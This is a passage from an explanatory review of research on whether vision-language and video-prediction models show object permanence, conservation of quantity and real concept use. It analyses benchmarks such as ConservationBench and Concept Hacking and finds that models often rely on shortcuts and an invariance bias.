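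"Gone" means only that the prediction was closer to an empty strip than to one with the ball. In the table's first row, the fall from 92 percent to zero came from a small change in e, from +0.014 to −0.030. The control value was −0.094, so the prediction still contained a trace of the ball, but one too weak to make "present" the better match.

### A ball inside a moving box

In the most revealing version of the test, a box closes over the ball, moves and later opens. The model must follow the visible box and also represent what is inside it.

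Xie and Alanwar used a probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder to detect whether the closed box contained a ball. Its accuracy stayed between 91 and 100 percent for the full 3.5 seconds they measured. When they applied the same probe to the predictor's output for the moment the box opened, it found the ball in only 2 percent of scenes where the ball had been in the box for half a second, and in none where it had been there longer. The encoder's output contained the information, but the predictor hardly used it, so probing only the encoder would have given the wrong impression of what the model predicts.

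The encoder processes the whole window of frames at once, including those in which the ball enters the box, so its success may not depend on memory either.

Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts a video piece by piece. It retained information about a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds, but not about a ball in a moving box. Likewise, children search for a toy under a cloth many months before they can find one that was moved while out of sight. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, retained almost no information about the ball.

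The main limitation is that all these measurements come from simple artificial scenes. The result also depends on how much of the picture the model can see. V-JEPA's training hides about 90 percent of each frame, while the main test leaves most of it visible. When the researchers also hid 90 percent of the surroundings in the test, one of the three model sizes kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the others still lost track of it within about 0.3 seconds. The encoder and predictor may therefore have some capacity for object permanence that the usual test conditions don't reveal.

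### Does a high IntPhys score mean that a model has permanence?

The version of V-JEPA 2 in the table scored 84.2 percent on IntPhys when Xie and Alanwar tested it, although it soon lost track of a hidden moving ball. To find out what a high IntPhys score depends on, they gave the predictor a little extra training on different kinds of artificial scenes and then repeated both tests.

| Extra training | IntPhys accuracy | Moving ball "present" after 1.07 seconds |
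|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 3 |
| Scenes with moving objects | 94.3 | 88 |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8 | 18 |

The last two versions score almost the same on IntPhys, but they differ by 70 points on the belief probe, which uses a hidden moving ball. With another scoring rule, the IntPhys gap was nearly three points, which is still much smaller. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents objects while they are hidden. This also weakens Garrido and colleagues' case that V-JEPA had acquired object permanence, although they tested an earlier model and used different settings.

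### Models that answer and models that predict

The evidence from IntPhys and IntPhys 2 is mostly negative for VLMs. Models from 2024 and 2025 performed close to chance when asked which events were possible. The newer VLMs in Ye and colleagues' cup game did much better over a few swaps when they could reason in writing. But the cups stay in view, so a model can follow the right cup and use general knowledge to conclude that the ball is still under it. Success is good evidence of tracking and of verbal knowledge that hidden objects persist, but it doesn't show that the model would detect a ball's failure to reappear from behind a screen.

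Video prediction models show some sensitivity to such events, at least in simple scenes, and they acquire it without language training. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos briefly represent some hidden objects but lose track of an object that moves inside a container. The activations of WAN and the other generators distinguish possible from impossible clips, which is a weaker finding.

The claim that abilities develop in reverse order applies only to VLMs. V-JEPA can't answer a question about a pulley or explain someone's intentions, so it has no late abilities to compare with its early ones. But its results show that a network can learn at least some expectations about hidden objects from video alone, so the poor performance of VLMs on these tests doesn't reflect a limit of neural networks in general.

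## Do models grasp that an amount stays the same when its appearance changes?

A conservation task changes how something looks without changing how much of it there is. Leading models seemed to do well on such tasks in CoreCognition, where GPT-5 scored 96 percent and people scored 89. But in Piaget's original tasks the correct answer is always that the amount is the same, so a model that gives this answer by default will appear to understand conservation. Researchers found this out in two steps, using two benchmarks with confusingly similar names.

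### ConserveBench: near-perfect scores on pouring, poor ones on counting

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of 365 questions called ConserveBench. In 39 of them, the model gets three pictures, and the prompt explains that they show a continuous process. For example, the first shows coloured water in a tall glass, the second a hand pouring it into a short glass, and the third the result. The other 326 use a single picture that resembles the last of the three, such as two rows of coins with different spacing. These questions cover only number and length, and nothing in them suggests that anyone has moved anything.

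GPT-4o did very well on the three-picture questions but badly on the single-picture ones. The researchers concluded that VLMs know the law of conservation without understanding more and less, which would be the opposite of what happens in children. A child who doesn't yet understand conservation usually has a basic idea of more and less, but the change in appearance disturbs it.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake from children, who often think a longer row has more. In 95 questions that test for the children's mistake, GPT-4o chose the shorter, denser row whenever it was wrong.

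In the researchers' examples, the two rows have equal numbers, so "the same" is the right answer with or without the preceding pictures. GPT-4o therefore didn't answer "the same" to everything. It did so when the question showed someone moving, pouring or reshaping something, which is how textbooks describe Piaget's experiments. The model may have recognised the type of question and given the familiar answer. ConserveBench couldn't rule this out, because none of its three-picture questions showed an amount that changed.

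On one pouring question, GPT-4o chose the wrong option and explained that some water might have spilled or soaked in. Luo and colleagues treated this explanation as a sign of sophisticated understanding. It is sensible about pouring in general, but it doesn't show that the model had checked the water in these pictures. Testing that would require leaving some of the water behind and seeing whether the answer changes.

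### ConservationBench: a matched control for every video

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. Three of them had also worked on the earlier study. Their benchmark, ConservationBench, has 192 videos in which an amount stays the same, 48 for each of four quantities. Each has a matched control, a near-identical video in which the amount changes.

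| Quantity | Amount stays the same | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Someone spreads out one of two rows of coins | A coin joins the row as it spreads |
| Length | Someone moves one of two equal straws | The straw is extendable and changes length |
| Volume | Someone pours all the liquid into a different glass | Much of the liquid stays in the first glass |
| Size | Someone reshapes a lump of playdough | Part of the playdough stays in the person's hand |

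The researchers varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the liquid, the direction in which a straw moves and the number of coins (three to eight). Every question has three options. For questions about number, the options are that the upper row has more, the lower row has more, or both rows have the same number.

Not all four quantities require a model to follow the event. The number and length questions compare two things that are both visible in the final image, so a person who missed the video could still count the coins. A wrong answer about coins may be an ordinary counting error, as in LEVANTE-bench, rather than a failure to track a change. The volume and size questions compare the first image with the last, and the shapes differ so much that it helps to see whether all the material was transferred.

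Models saw 3, 5, 7, 9 or 16 frames of each video. The frames were evenly spaced, chosen by people or chosen by another model, and the question came with one of four prompts. These 60 combinations, applied to 384 videos, gave 23,040 questions. The team tested 112 VLMs.

For comparison, six adults answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98.35 percent right, after the team excluded a seventh who seemed to be guessing. No children took the test, so the six-to-eight age range for grasping conservation comes from the classic tasks, not these videos.

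### What a habit or a guess would score

The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model answers both the original item and its matched control correctly. It matters because a model can get a respectable average score with a simple strategy. The table gives the expected scores, in percent, for three strategies that ignore the video.

| Strategy | Amount stays the same | Controls | Average | Pairwise |
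|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "the same" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Guess among the three options | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| Toss a coin between "the same" and the right direction of change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues compare pairwise accuracy with a chance level of 33.3 percent, but that is the chance level for a single question. Random guessing gets both questions in a pair right with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1 percent.

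A model could plausibly use the last strategy in the table, because the added coin in the number controls always goes to the row that spreads out. The model might answer "the same" with probability s and otherwise say that the longer row has more. It would then be right on a fraction s of the original number videos and 1 − s of the controls, so its average would be exactly 50 percent. Its pairwise accuracy would be s(1 − s), which is at most 25 percent.

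A model whose average is clearly above 50 percent, or whose pairwise accuracy is clearly above 25 percent, must have some ability to distinguish videos where the amount changes from videos where it doesn't.

### The results

Average accuracy ranged from 20 to 69 percent. The table shows a selection of the models, with scores in percent.

| | Amount stays the same | Controls | Average | Pairwise |
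|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 83.0 | 46.4 | 64.7 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 63.7 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 60.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.6 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.7 | 22.0 | 55.8 | 17.3 |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 49.4 | 1.6 |

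The last model in the table shows why the controls were necessary. It has only a billion parameters and answers "the same" almost every time. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original videos and ranked 20th out of 112 by average score, but it got almost no pairs right.

Most models had a milder form of this invariance bias, a tendency to answer "the same" whether or not the amount has changed. Across all models, scores on the original videos and on the controls had a correlation of −0.51, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Differences in invariance bias would produce this pattern, because answering "the same" is right on an original video and wrong on a control. If the models had differed mainly in how well they understood conservation, the correlation would have been positive.

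Pairwise accuracy was below 10 percent for 82 of the models. Twenty-seven models scored above the correct chance level. Some of the low scores come from cruder response patterns than invariance bias. Two LLaVA models got about a third of the questions right on each kind of video but never got both questions in a pair right. A model that always chose the same letter would get this result if the options came in the same order within each pair.

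### Is "cannot" the right word?

The paper's title is too strong for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "the same" on 94 percent of the original videos. It got 44 percent of the controls right, so it answered "the same" on at most 56 percent of them. A habit of answering "the same" can't explain this gap of at least 38 percentage points. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 29 points for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and at least 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

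These were the only three models with a pairwise accuracy above 33.3 percent, but that figure has no special significance. GPT-5 fell short of it by a fraction of a point, and its answers differed by at least 27 points, more than Claude's. Eight of the 112 models scored above 25 percent, the most a model can score by ignoring the change.

Still, the three best models can't reliably tell when an amount has changed. They missed more than half of the changes, while people noticed nearly all of them.

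The models' mistakes are also unlike a young child's. A five-year-old who thinks a longer row always has more would be wrong on every original number video but right on every number control, where the longer row does have more. A model with invariance bias would be right on the originals and wrong on the controls. Both would get a pairwise accuracy of zero, and neither has a reliable grasp of number, but it would be misleading to describe the model as stuck at the child's stage. Its bias looks more like the result of learning the rule of conservation and applying it too widely.

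### What models answer when there is nothing to see

To find out where the bias comes from, Luo and colleagues retested 62 of the models, first with plain white images in place of the frames and then with no images. They scored the answers as if the amount had stayed the same.

The paper describes its most prominent result with blank images, 85.7 percent, in two different ways. In the main text, it is the share of the original questions that models answered correctly with blank images, compared with only about 60 percent with real ones. In the chart's caption, it is the share of "the same" answers with real images that stayed "the same" with blank ones. By that account, 71.5 percent of "more" answers and 75.4 percent of "less" answers switched to "the same".

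The caption is almost certainly right. Without the pictures, an original question and its control have identical wording, so a model can't tell them apart and should answer "the same" equally often on both. If the percentages were grouped by the correct answer, the figure for the original questions would have to match the average for the controls, so it couldn't be ten points higher than either of them.

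The accuracy with blank images is still easy to estimate. If about 60 percent of the answers to the original videos were "the same", then the share with blank images is roughly

0.60 × 0.857 + 0.40 × 0.73 ≈ 0.81

So models answered "the same" about 81 percent of the time with blank images, not 86 percent. With no images, they kept 73.7 percent of their "same" answers and switched about 69 percent of their other answers to "the same", so they gave that answer roughly 72 percent of the time overall.

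Luo and colleagues' main point still holds after the correction. The wording of the question alone makes models favour "the same", and real pictures of an unchanged amount make them less likely to give this correct answer. The researchers conclude that faulty visual processing overrides a correct assumption. The results fit that conclusion, but the size of the effect is uncertain because "the same" is a reasonable answer to a blank picture, since two rows with no coins have the same number. This may also be why the bias was stronger with blank images than with no image.

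Models that did better on the original videos also tended to answer "the same" more often when given blank images (a correlation of 0.58) or text alone (0.48). The correlation remained positive when ten models could also answer "I don't know". High scores on the original videos therefore partly reflect a model's bias toward answering "the same".

### Definitions and captions

The team also added information to the question. In one run, they first gave 12 models a definition of conservation. In another, they gave the models a caption describing the video, either with the frames or instead of them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

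| | Number | Length | Volume | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a definition, amount stays the same | 86 | 80 | 68 | 74 |
| With a definition, controls | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| With captions, amount stays the same | 78 | 85 | 1 | 4 |
| With captions, controls | 6 | 11 | 80 | 68 |

The definition did not help models notice a change. Like the concept descriptions that raised scores on CoreCognition, it gives away the answer to the original videos, and it points to the wrong answer on the controls. Luo and colleagues report that the models did about as badly on the controls without it, so the definition may not have made the bias worse. But a benchmark without controls would have recorded only the good scores in the first row.

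With the captions, the models still favoured "the same" for number and length, but for volume and size they almost always answered that the amount had changed, even when it hadn't. Luo and colleagues suggest that a description of pouring or flattening leads the models to predict a change. Whatever the reason, presenting the same event differently can reverse the invariance bias, so it is not a fixed belief about the physical world.

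They also conclude that the problem lies in physical reasoning and not only in vision, since the models failed even when given written descriptions of the situation. The number and length results don't establish this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the captions, and it got only 22 percent of the controls right when tested itself. Reviewers checked its captions, but a caption can be accurate and still fail to mention that someone added a coin. A model relying on that caption would answer wrongly however well it reasoned. The volume and size results are better evidence for their conclusion, because a plain description of someone pouring water gives no reason to think the amount has changed.

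### More frames, better prompts and larger models

Showing the models more frames didn't help, which suggests that they didn't fail because they saw too little of the event. Extra frames made no difference for number and length. For volume and size, the only significant difference was that seven frames worked slightly better than nine, which is probably an accident. Choosing the frames carefully didn't help either. Evenly spaced frames led to better results on volume and size than frames picked by people or by a model trained to find informative moments.

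On number and length, the models scored slightly higher when told that the images showed a continuous process and slightly lower when asked to describe the images before answering. On volume and size, neither prompt had a significant effect. These averages include many weak models and could hide a benefit for strong ones, so the team repeated the analysis with the 15 best. Neither the prompt nor the number of frames had a significant effect on those models, though a sample that small would reveal only fairly large effects.

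Asking a model to describe some pictures differs from training it to reason at length. The full results include both ordinary ("Instruct") and reasoning ("Thinking") versions of Qwen3-VL, in four sizes. They also allow comparisons between models of different sizes within a family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Pairwise accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 2 / 4 / 8 / 32 | 5.6 / 6.8 / 8.6 / 31.2 |
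| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 2 / 4 / 8 / 32 | 2.5 / 6.7 / 7.4 / 20.2 |
| InternVL3 | 1 / 2 / 8 / 14 / 38 / 78 | 0.5 / 2.8 / 8.1 / 11.0 / 29.4 / 16.0 |

The reasoning version did worse at every size, though the difference was negligible at 4 billion parameters. In the cup game, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 did very well over a few swaps when it could reason first. Part of the difference may be technical, since the smallest reasoning model scored below the guessing rate on both kinds of video. This suggests that many of its answers didn't match any option and were counted as wrong.

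The paper's conclusion seems too negative for only one factor, model size. Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models gain little ability to reason about conservation. They fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size. Size accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in scores on the original videos but 24 percent on the controls, where larger models did better.

But invariance bias alone can push the score on the original videos close to 100, so that score is less informative than the one on the controls. The controls test whether a model notices a change, and on them both families in the table improve greatly between 8 billion parameters and 32 or 38 billion. InternVL3 then declines at 78 billion, so size is not all that matters, but the results don't support the view that it makes no difference.

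### Training on physical common sense

Cosmos Reason is a VLM with extra training on physical common sense and on reasoning for robots. If models failed simply because they lacked such training, it should have done better than most. On the controls, it got 0.3 percent right for number, 4.5 percent for length, 22.9 percent for volume and 10.8 percent for size, all below chance.

This result shows that a model can have a strong invariance bias even after training in physical reasoning. But Cosmos Reason didn't train on pairs like these, so the result doesn't rule out that training could remove the bias. Many exercises in physical common sense reward knowing what usually happens, and usually nobody adds a coin to the row. Luo and colleagues argue that even training on conservation videos is unlikely to solve the underlying problem, but they didn't test this, though the experiment would be fairly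 simple.

### Confident mistakes and the first frame

The team looked inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to see how the mistakes arise. They first measured its confidence, defined as the difference between the log-probabilities of its two most likely answers. On the controls, the model was more confident when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it was right. It was also less confident in its correct answers on the controls than in those on the original videos. This is what one would expect if the model starts out favouring "the same" and detecting a change only just outweighs that preference.

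They then examined the model's attention weights, which control how much information each part of the input contributes at a given step. They added up the weights for each of the seven frames at the point where the model settles on an answer. When the model wrongly answered "the same" on a control, it gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it answered correctly. This difference appeared in the late layers of the network, but not when the model made other mistakes, such as saying that the wrong row had more.

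Luo and colleagues infer that the model anchors on the starting state and doesn't update it. They call the analysis preliminary, and it doesn't establish the direction of causation. Attention to the first frame might lead the model to answer "the same", or an existing bias towards that answer might make it use the later frames less. The number videos could test this, because their questions concern only the final image. If the first frame causes the mistake, removing it should help the model detect the added coin.

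An answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model can also describe what happened correctly and still fail to use that description. In a control task for volume, someone pours only part of the liquid into a second glass. The model compared the levels in the two glasses and wrote that the original liquid seemed to have been divided between them. That observation is enough to answer the question, since a part is less than the whole, but the model concluded that the levels looked similar and the amounts were the same.

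In an October interview, Yijiang Li, who also led the work on CoreCognition, argued that knowing a physical rule is different from being able to apply it to events as they unfold, and that the main obstacle is keeping track of the state of objects over time (Smith, 2026, *Interview with William Yijiang Li*). The first claim fits nearly all the evidence. The second fits the results for volume and size better than those for number, because the models did badly on number even though the final image alone contains the answer.

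### Earlier scores and newer models

These results cast doubt on the high conservation scores from CoreCognition. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 92 percent there and 90 percent on ConservationBench's original videos, but got only 17 percent of ConservationBench's pairs right. GPT-5, which did even better on CoreCognition, got a third of the pairs right. If "the same" is the correct answer to most of CoreCognition's conservation questions, its scores largely reflect how readily a model gives that answer. GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4o would then be weak evidence that models had caught up on this school-age ability, and their real deficit on early abilities would be larger than the CoreCognition averages suggest.

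All the leading models in the ranking date from 2025, and there seem to be no published ConservationBench scores for 2026 models. The newer models probably do better, as they do on BabyVision when using Python. Python would also make the number controls easy, since a program can count eight coins in an image. It would help much less with the playdough, where a model has to detect what stayed in the person's hand.

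## Do right answers come from the concept or from a shortcut?

A model that answers "the same" to every question about pouring will get Piaget's classic items right without using the pictures. It is using a shortcut, which is a cue or habit that gives right answers on the usual items without the concept being tested. Trained networks tend to pick up shortcuts, which researchers call shortcut learning, because training rewards a right answer however the network reached it. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. It will still label nearly every cow correctly, but it will fail on a cow on a beach.

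Standard psychology items are especially vulnerable to shortcuts. A VLM's training text probably includes many descriptions of famous experiments with their answers, whereas an infant watching the drawbridge has never read about object permanence. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with six optical illusions. In one, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Five leading models of 2025 could name every illusion and give the usual question and its answer. The team then mixed the originals with altered versions in which, for example, the two circles really differed in size. The models got 51 percent of the mixed set right, about what guessing would give, but only 24 percent of the altered versions. Half the pictures were originals, so the models must have got about 78 percent of those right.

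### An even bridge and a tapering one

Concept Hacking, the small paired experiment that accompanied CoreCognition, applies the same idea to early abilities. Li and colleagues took 45 items from the benchmark and made an altered version of each. The question and the irrelevant details stay the same, but a change to the picture reverses the correct answer.

One standard item shows a bridge that runs out to sea and only seems to get narrower. The altered picture has the same camera angle and textures, but the bridge really tapers. The table shows what different models would answer.

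| What the model does | Even bridge | Tapering bridge | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the rule that distance only makes things look narrower | "Same width" (right) | "Same width" (wrong) | Shortcut |
| Reports the surface appearance | "Narrower" (wrong) | "Narrower" (right) | Core deficit |
| Has the concept and applies it to the picture | "Same width" (right) | "Narrower" (right) | Core knowledge |
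| Gets both the wrong way round | "Narrower" (wrong) | "Same width" (wrong) | Core deficit |

A model that reports surface appearance gets the tapering bridge right for the wrong reason, so Li and colleagues count any wrong answer on the standard item as a core deficit, whatever the model answers on the altered one.

These interpretations make sense only for a pattern across many pairs. On a single pair of two-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a one in four chance of seeming to have core knowledge and the same chance of seeming to use a shortcut.

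### Where the models fell

*Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 209 models and plots each one's accuracy on the standard items against its accuracy on the altered ones. One group did well on the altered items but worse than chance on the standard ones, like the model that reports surface appearances. Another group, which included GPT-4o, showed the opposite pattern, like the model that recites the rule. Most models scored above chance on both versions but below people. People did about equally well on the two versions, unlike almost all the models.

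GPT-4o's explanations suggest how it went wrong. When shown the bridge that really tapered, it wrote that "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width", which would have been a good explanation of the original picture. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave much the same reasoning for the altered and standard versions of an item, and concluded that it was relying on a familiar pattern rather than the image.

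### How much can 45 pairs show?

The 45 pairs cover nine abilities, with about five pairs each, too few to show which abilities depend most on shortcuts. Even the overall scores are rough, because on 45 questions luck typically moves a score near 50 percent by about 7 points, and the gap between a model's scores on the two versions by about 10. That makes it unsurprising that few models scored the same on both versions, although people did.

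Some models also fall into the two opposite groups by luck. A model that guesses on every question has about a 50% probability of scoring above chance on one version and below it on the other. But its scores would rarely be far from chance, so models with a very large gap between the two scores probably have a real bias.

Some altered pictures may also be ambiguous. The edges of a level bridge converge towards a point on the horizon if its width is even, and towards a point below the horizon if it tapers. A bridge of even width that slopes down towards the water can have exactly the same outline as a level one that tapers. Real bridges hardly ever taper, so a sensible viewer who couldn't tell would guess that the width was even. People scored well on the altered items, which suggests that most of the pictures were clear enough, but this one may still have been ambiguous.

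A model can also fail an altered item for a simpler reason than lacking the concept. It might understand perceptual constancy but fail to see the taper. Conversely, a model without the concept might get both versions right because the edited picture looks odd and the model gives the less usual answer to odd pictures.

The paper makes conflicting statements about model size. According to its key finding and a chart caption, shortcuts and deficits increase as models grow. But the main text reports no straightforward relation between size and susceptibility, and many of the models it describes as relying on shortcuts were small and weak. It also names GPT-4o as one of the largest models in that group, though OpenAI has not published its size. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that being large did not prevent a model from using shortcuts.

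### Minimal pairs in video

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses matched pairs on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), has 55,000 questions about physical events. Each video has a near-identical partner with the same question and the opposite answer. The videos come from nine sources, including robot recordings, first-person footage and intuitive physics tests.

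The score is pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 25 percent. People scored 92.9 percent and the best open model 40.2 percent.

That 40.2 percent may still overstate what the model knew. Suppose it could really answer a share k of the pairs and guessed on the rest:

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.402

Then k is about 0.20. If the model instead gave the same answer twice whenever it didn't know, k would be 0.40. On these assumptions, the best open model of mid-2025 could reliably answer between 20% and 40% of the pairs.

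Newer models also struggled with a similar test. *TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of videos that show the same things and differ only in timing. Of the more than 20 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best told the two videos apart in 48.2 percent of cases, compared with 98.2 percent for people. The test measures how well models follow events in time, which is only part of what MVP tests.

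*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of videos, one showing the expected event and the other something unexpected. In one example, a ball rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them, and the dominoes stay up. GPT-4o described the expected collision anyway. When the dominoes fell although nothing had touched them, it wrongly attributed the fall to energy transferred from the ball. GPT-4o got 31 percent of the 168 test pairs right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 33 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent if every question has two possible answers.

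The results for object permanence were worse. In one category, things appear or vanish without a cause, such as a ball that disappears after going behind something. Neither model got any pairs right, though the percentages imply that there were only nine pairs. A model that accepts every video as physically possible would also get none right.

The same team found that an open model, VideoLLaMA3, could identify the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. Extra training on physics questions made its false account of the collision more elaborate. Training on 660 matched pairs, with answers that described the visible events first, raised its score from 14 to 42 percent. Training can therefore reduce this kind of shortcut, but it seems to require examples in which the usual answer is wrong.

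### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

Other researchers have also asked models to count the parts of altered familiar objects, like the five-legged cats in KidVis. Vo and colleagues added a leg to 91 kinds of animal and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also changed flags, chessboards and other game boards, and used grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of usual and altered pictures and tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives both sets of results in percent.

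| | Vo and colleagues | Alzahrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 16 |
| Correct on unaltered pictures | 100 | 91.6 |
| Correct on altered pictures | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| Gave the expected but wrong answer | 75.7 | 39.1 |
| People on altered pictures | about 45 to 96 | 97.5 |

The 17.1 percent is an average over seven tasks. One task uses optical illusions. Its questions have only two possible answers, and its score includes the unaltered originals. Without that task, the average is about 11 percent. The score for animals with an extra leg is 2 percent.

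The two studies used different pictures and models, so the higher score in the second doesn't measure progress. The human scores aren't comparable either. People in the first study worked under a time limit, while the 97.5 percent in the second comes from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes.

The errors are strong evidence of a shortcut because they are predictable. In *CounterCount*, 77 percent of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual count. Models that were just bad at counting would have spread their errors over more numbers. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added.

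Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual pictures, at 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 65 and 62 percent. These scores come from tests with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points, but the team did not report this comparison for the two proprietary models. Warning all the models that some pictures were unrealistic raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

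At least some models seem to have the necessary visual information, but recognising the familiar object seems to trigger the usual answer. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of the models' image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95 percent of the time. Removing the background raised the models' own accuracy from 17 to 38 percent. Alzahrani and colleagues got a smaller gain, 4.3 points, by blurring everything except the parts to be counted.

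The evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely more on shortcuts. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer more often than smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, however, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3.

As with the five-legged cats, the models' general knowledge is correct, but they answer from it instead of from the picture. These tests therefore support Li and colleagues' claim that familiar patterns can override the image, but not their further claim that the models lack core knowledge.

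### Are the late abilities inflated too?

The reversal compares models' scores on late and early abilities, and shortcuts could raise either set of scores. If they raise the late scores more, the true late advantage is smaller than the observed one by the difference between the two increases. Concept Hacking can't measure how much shortcuts raise the late scores, because Li and colleagues class all nine of its abilities as low-level. It has no altered items for tool use, mechanical reasoning or intentionality, the three abilities on which models look most advanced.

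Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Video-Index*, which audits 115 video benchmarks. They gave models progressively more of each question, starting with only the answer options, and compared their scores with Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on the full video. A benchmark "breaks" when a model with incomplete information gets within five points of that score. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before any model had seen a frame. The answer options were enough to break 17 of them, while 13 also required the question text and 5 required the answers to other questions.

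On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the shortcuts that worked tended to be using only the question text or captions of the frames. On spatial and physical benchmarks, they tended to be using only the answer options or putting the frames out of order. The answer options were enough especially often where Gemini's own score was close to chance, which leaves little score to inflate. Where the question text was enough, Gemini mostly scored far above chance. This suggests that shortcuts inflate high scores on advanced tasks more than low scores on physical ones, which would make *a* larger than *b* and the reversal smaller than it looks.

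The audit did not break down its results by Piaget's stages, though, and CoreCognition's annotators tried to exclude questions that text alone could answer. Conservation is also a clear case of an early ability with an inflated score. For most models, a is probably above zero, but nobody has measured whether it exceeds b.

Whether a late score is too high also depends on what it is supposed to measure. A model that answers a question about a pulley from the text alone may know a lot about pulleys. Its score is too high only as a measure of whether it can work out what the pulley in the picture will do.

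Altered items for the late abilities would be easy to design. Two meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so a matched picture could show a small gap between them, and the model would have to say whether the second gear turns. The nearest existing test is the part of Zhao and colleagues' benchmark in which an action lacks its usual result, such as a hammer hitting glass without breaking it. GPT-4o got 10 of those 19 pairs right, and 7 of the 22 pairs in which an object narrowly misses another. Both results are far below its 78 percent on CoreCognition's mechanical reasoning questions, but the tasks are different and each pair requires two right answers, so the difference only hints at how much that score might fall on altered items.

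## Why would training yield advanced skills without basic ones?

Shortcuts explain how a model can answer correctly without a concept, but not why ordinary training fails to teach it. Researchers have proposed at least five possible causes: what people leave out of captions, the way the network processes images, missing foundations, no experience of acting in the world, and difficulty retrieving knowledge the model already has.

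A full explanation has to account for both the high scores on tools and pulleys and the low scores on hidden objects. The overall order of abilities depends heavily on how researchers sorted them, so it makes more sense to judge each explanation by how well it accounts for the specific weaknesses: losing track of hidden objects, missing a change in an amount, and giving the usual answer when the picture shows something unusual.

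### People don't write down the obvious

The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe" because everyone already knows that people breathe. Language models trained on such text wrongly rated murder as more frequent than breathing. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between what happens and what people write about.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that the same bias weakens VLMs. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't count the people behind the field. Hardly anyone who captions a picture of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will come down. People are following what the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. The same rule could explain the advanced skills. Many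 readers don't know how pulleys work, so people have often explained them in writing.

To measure the bias, Kamath and colleagues searched the training text of several models for words that signal spatial relations, counts, negation or order in time. They then checked 100 hits of each kind by hand to see whether the text described something of that kind in the picture. The table shows their estimates as percentages of all texts.

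| Training data | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Order in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of LAION captions.

The OpenCLIP models, which pick the caption that best matches a picture, were trained only on LAION. They got 26 to 31 percent right when choosing between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", where chance is 25 percent. They were also close to chance at telling whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. They did worse than chance on negation because they tended to ignore the word "not". They did best on counting, which was also the best represented of the four skills in their training data, though the counting test pictures came from LAION itself.

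If people everywhere leave the same things out of their captions, more captions won't help. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pictures. Larger models with more data got better at counting, but they barely improved at negation and didn't improve at all at spatial relations or order in time. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

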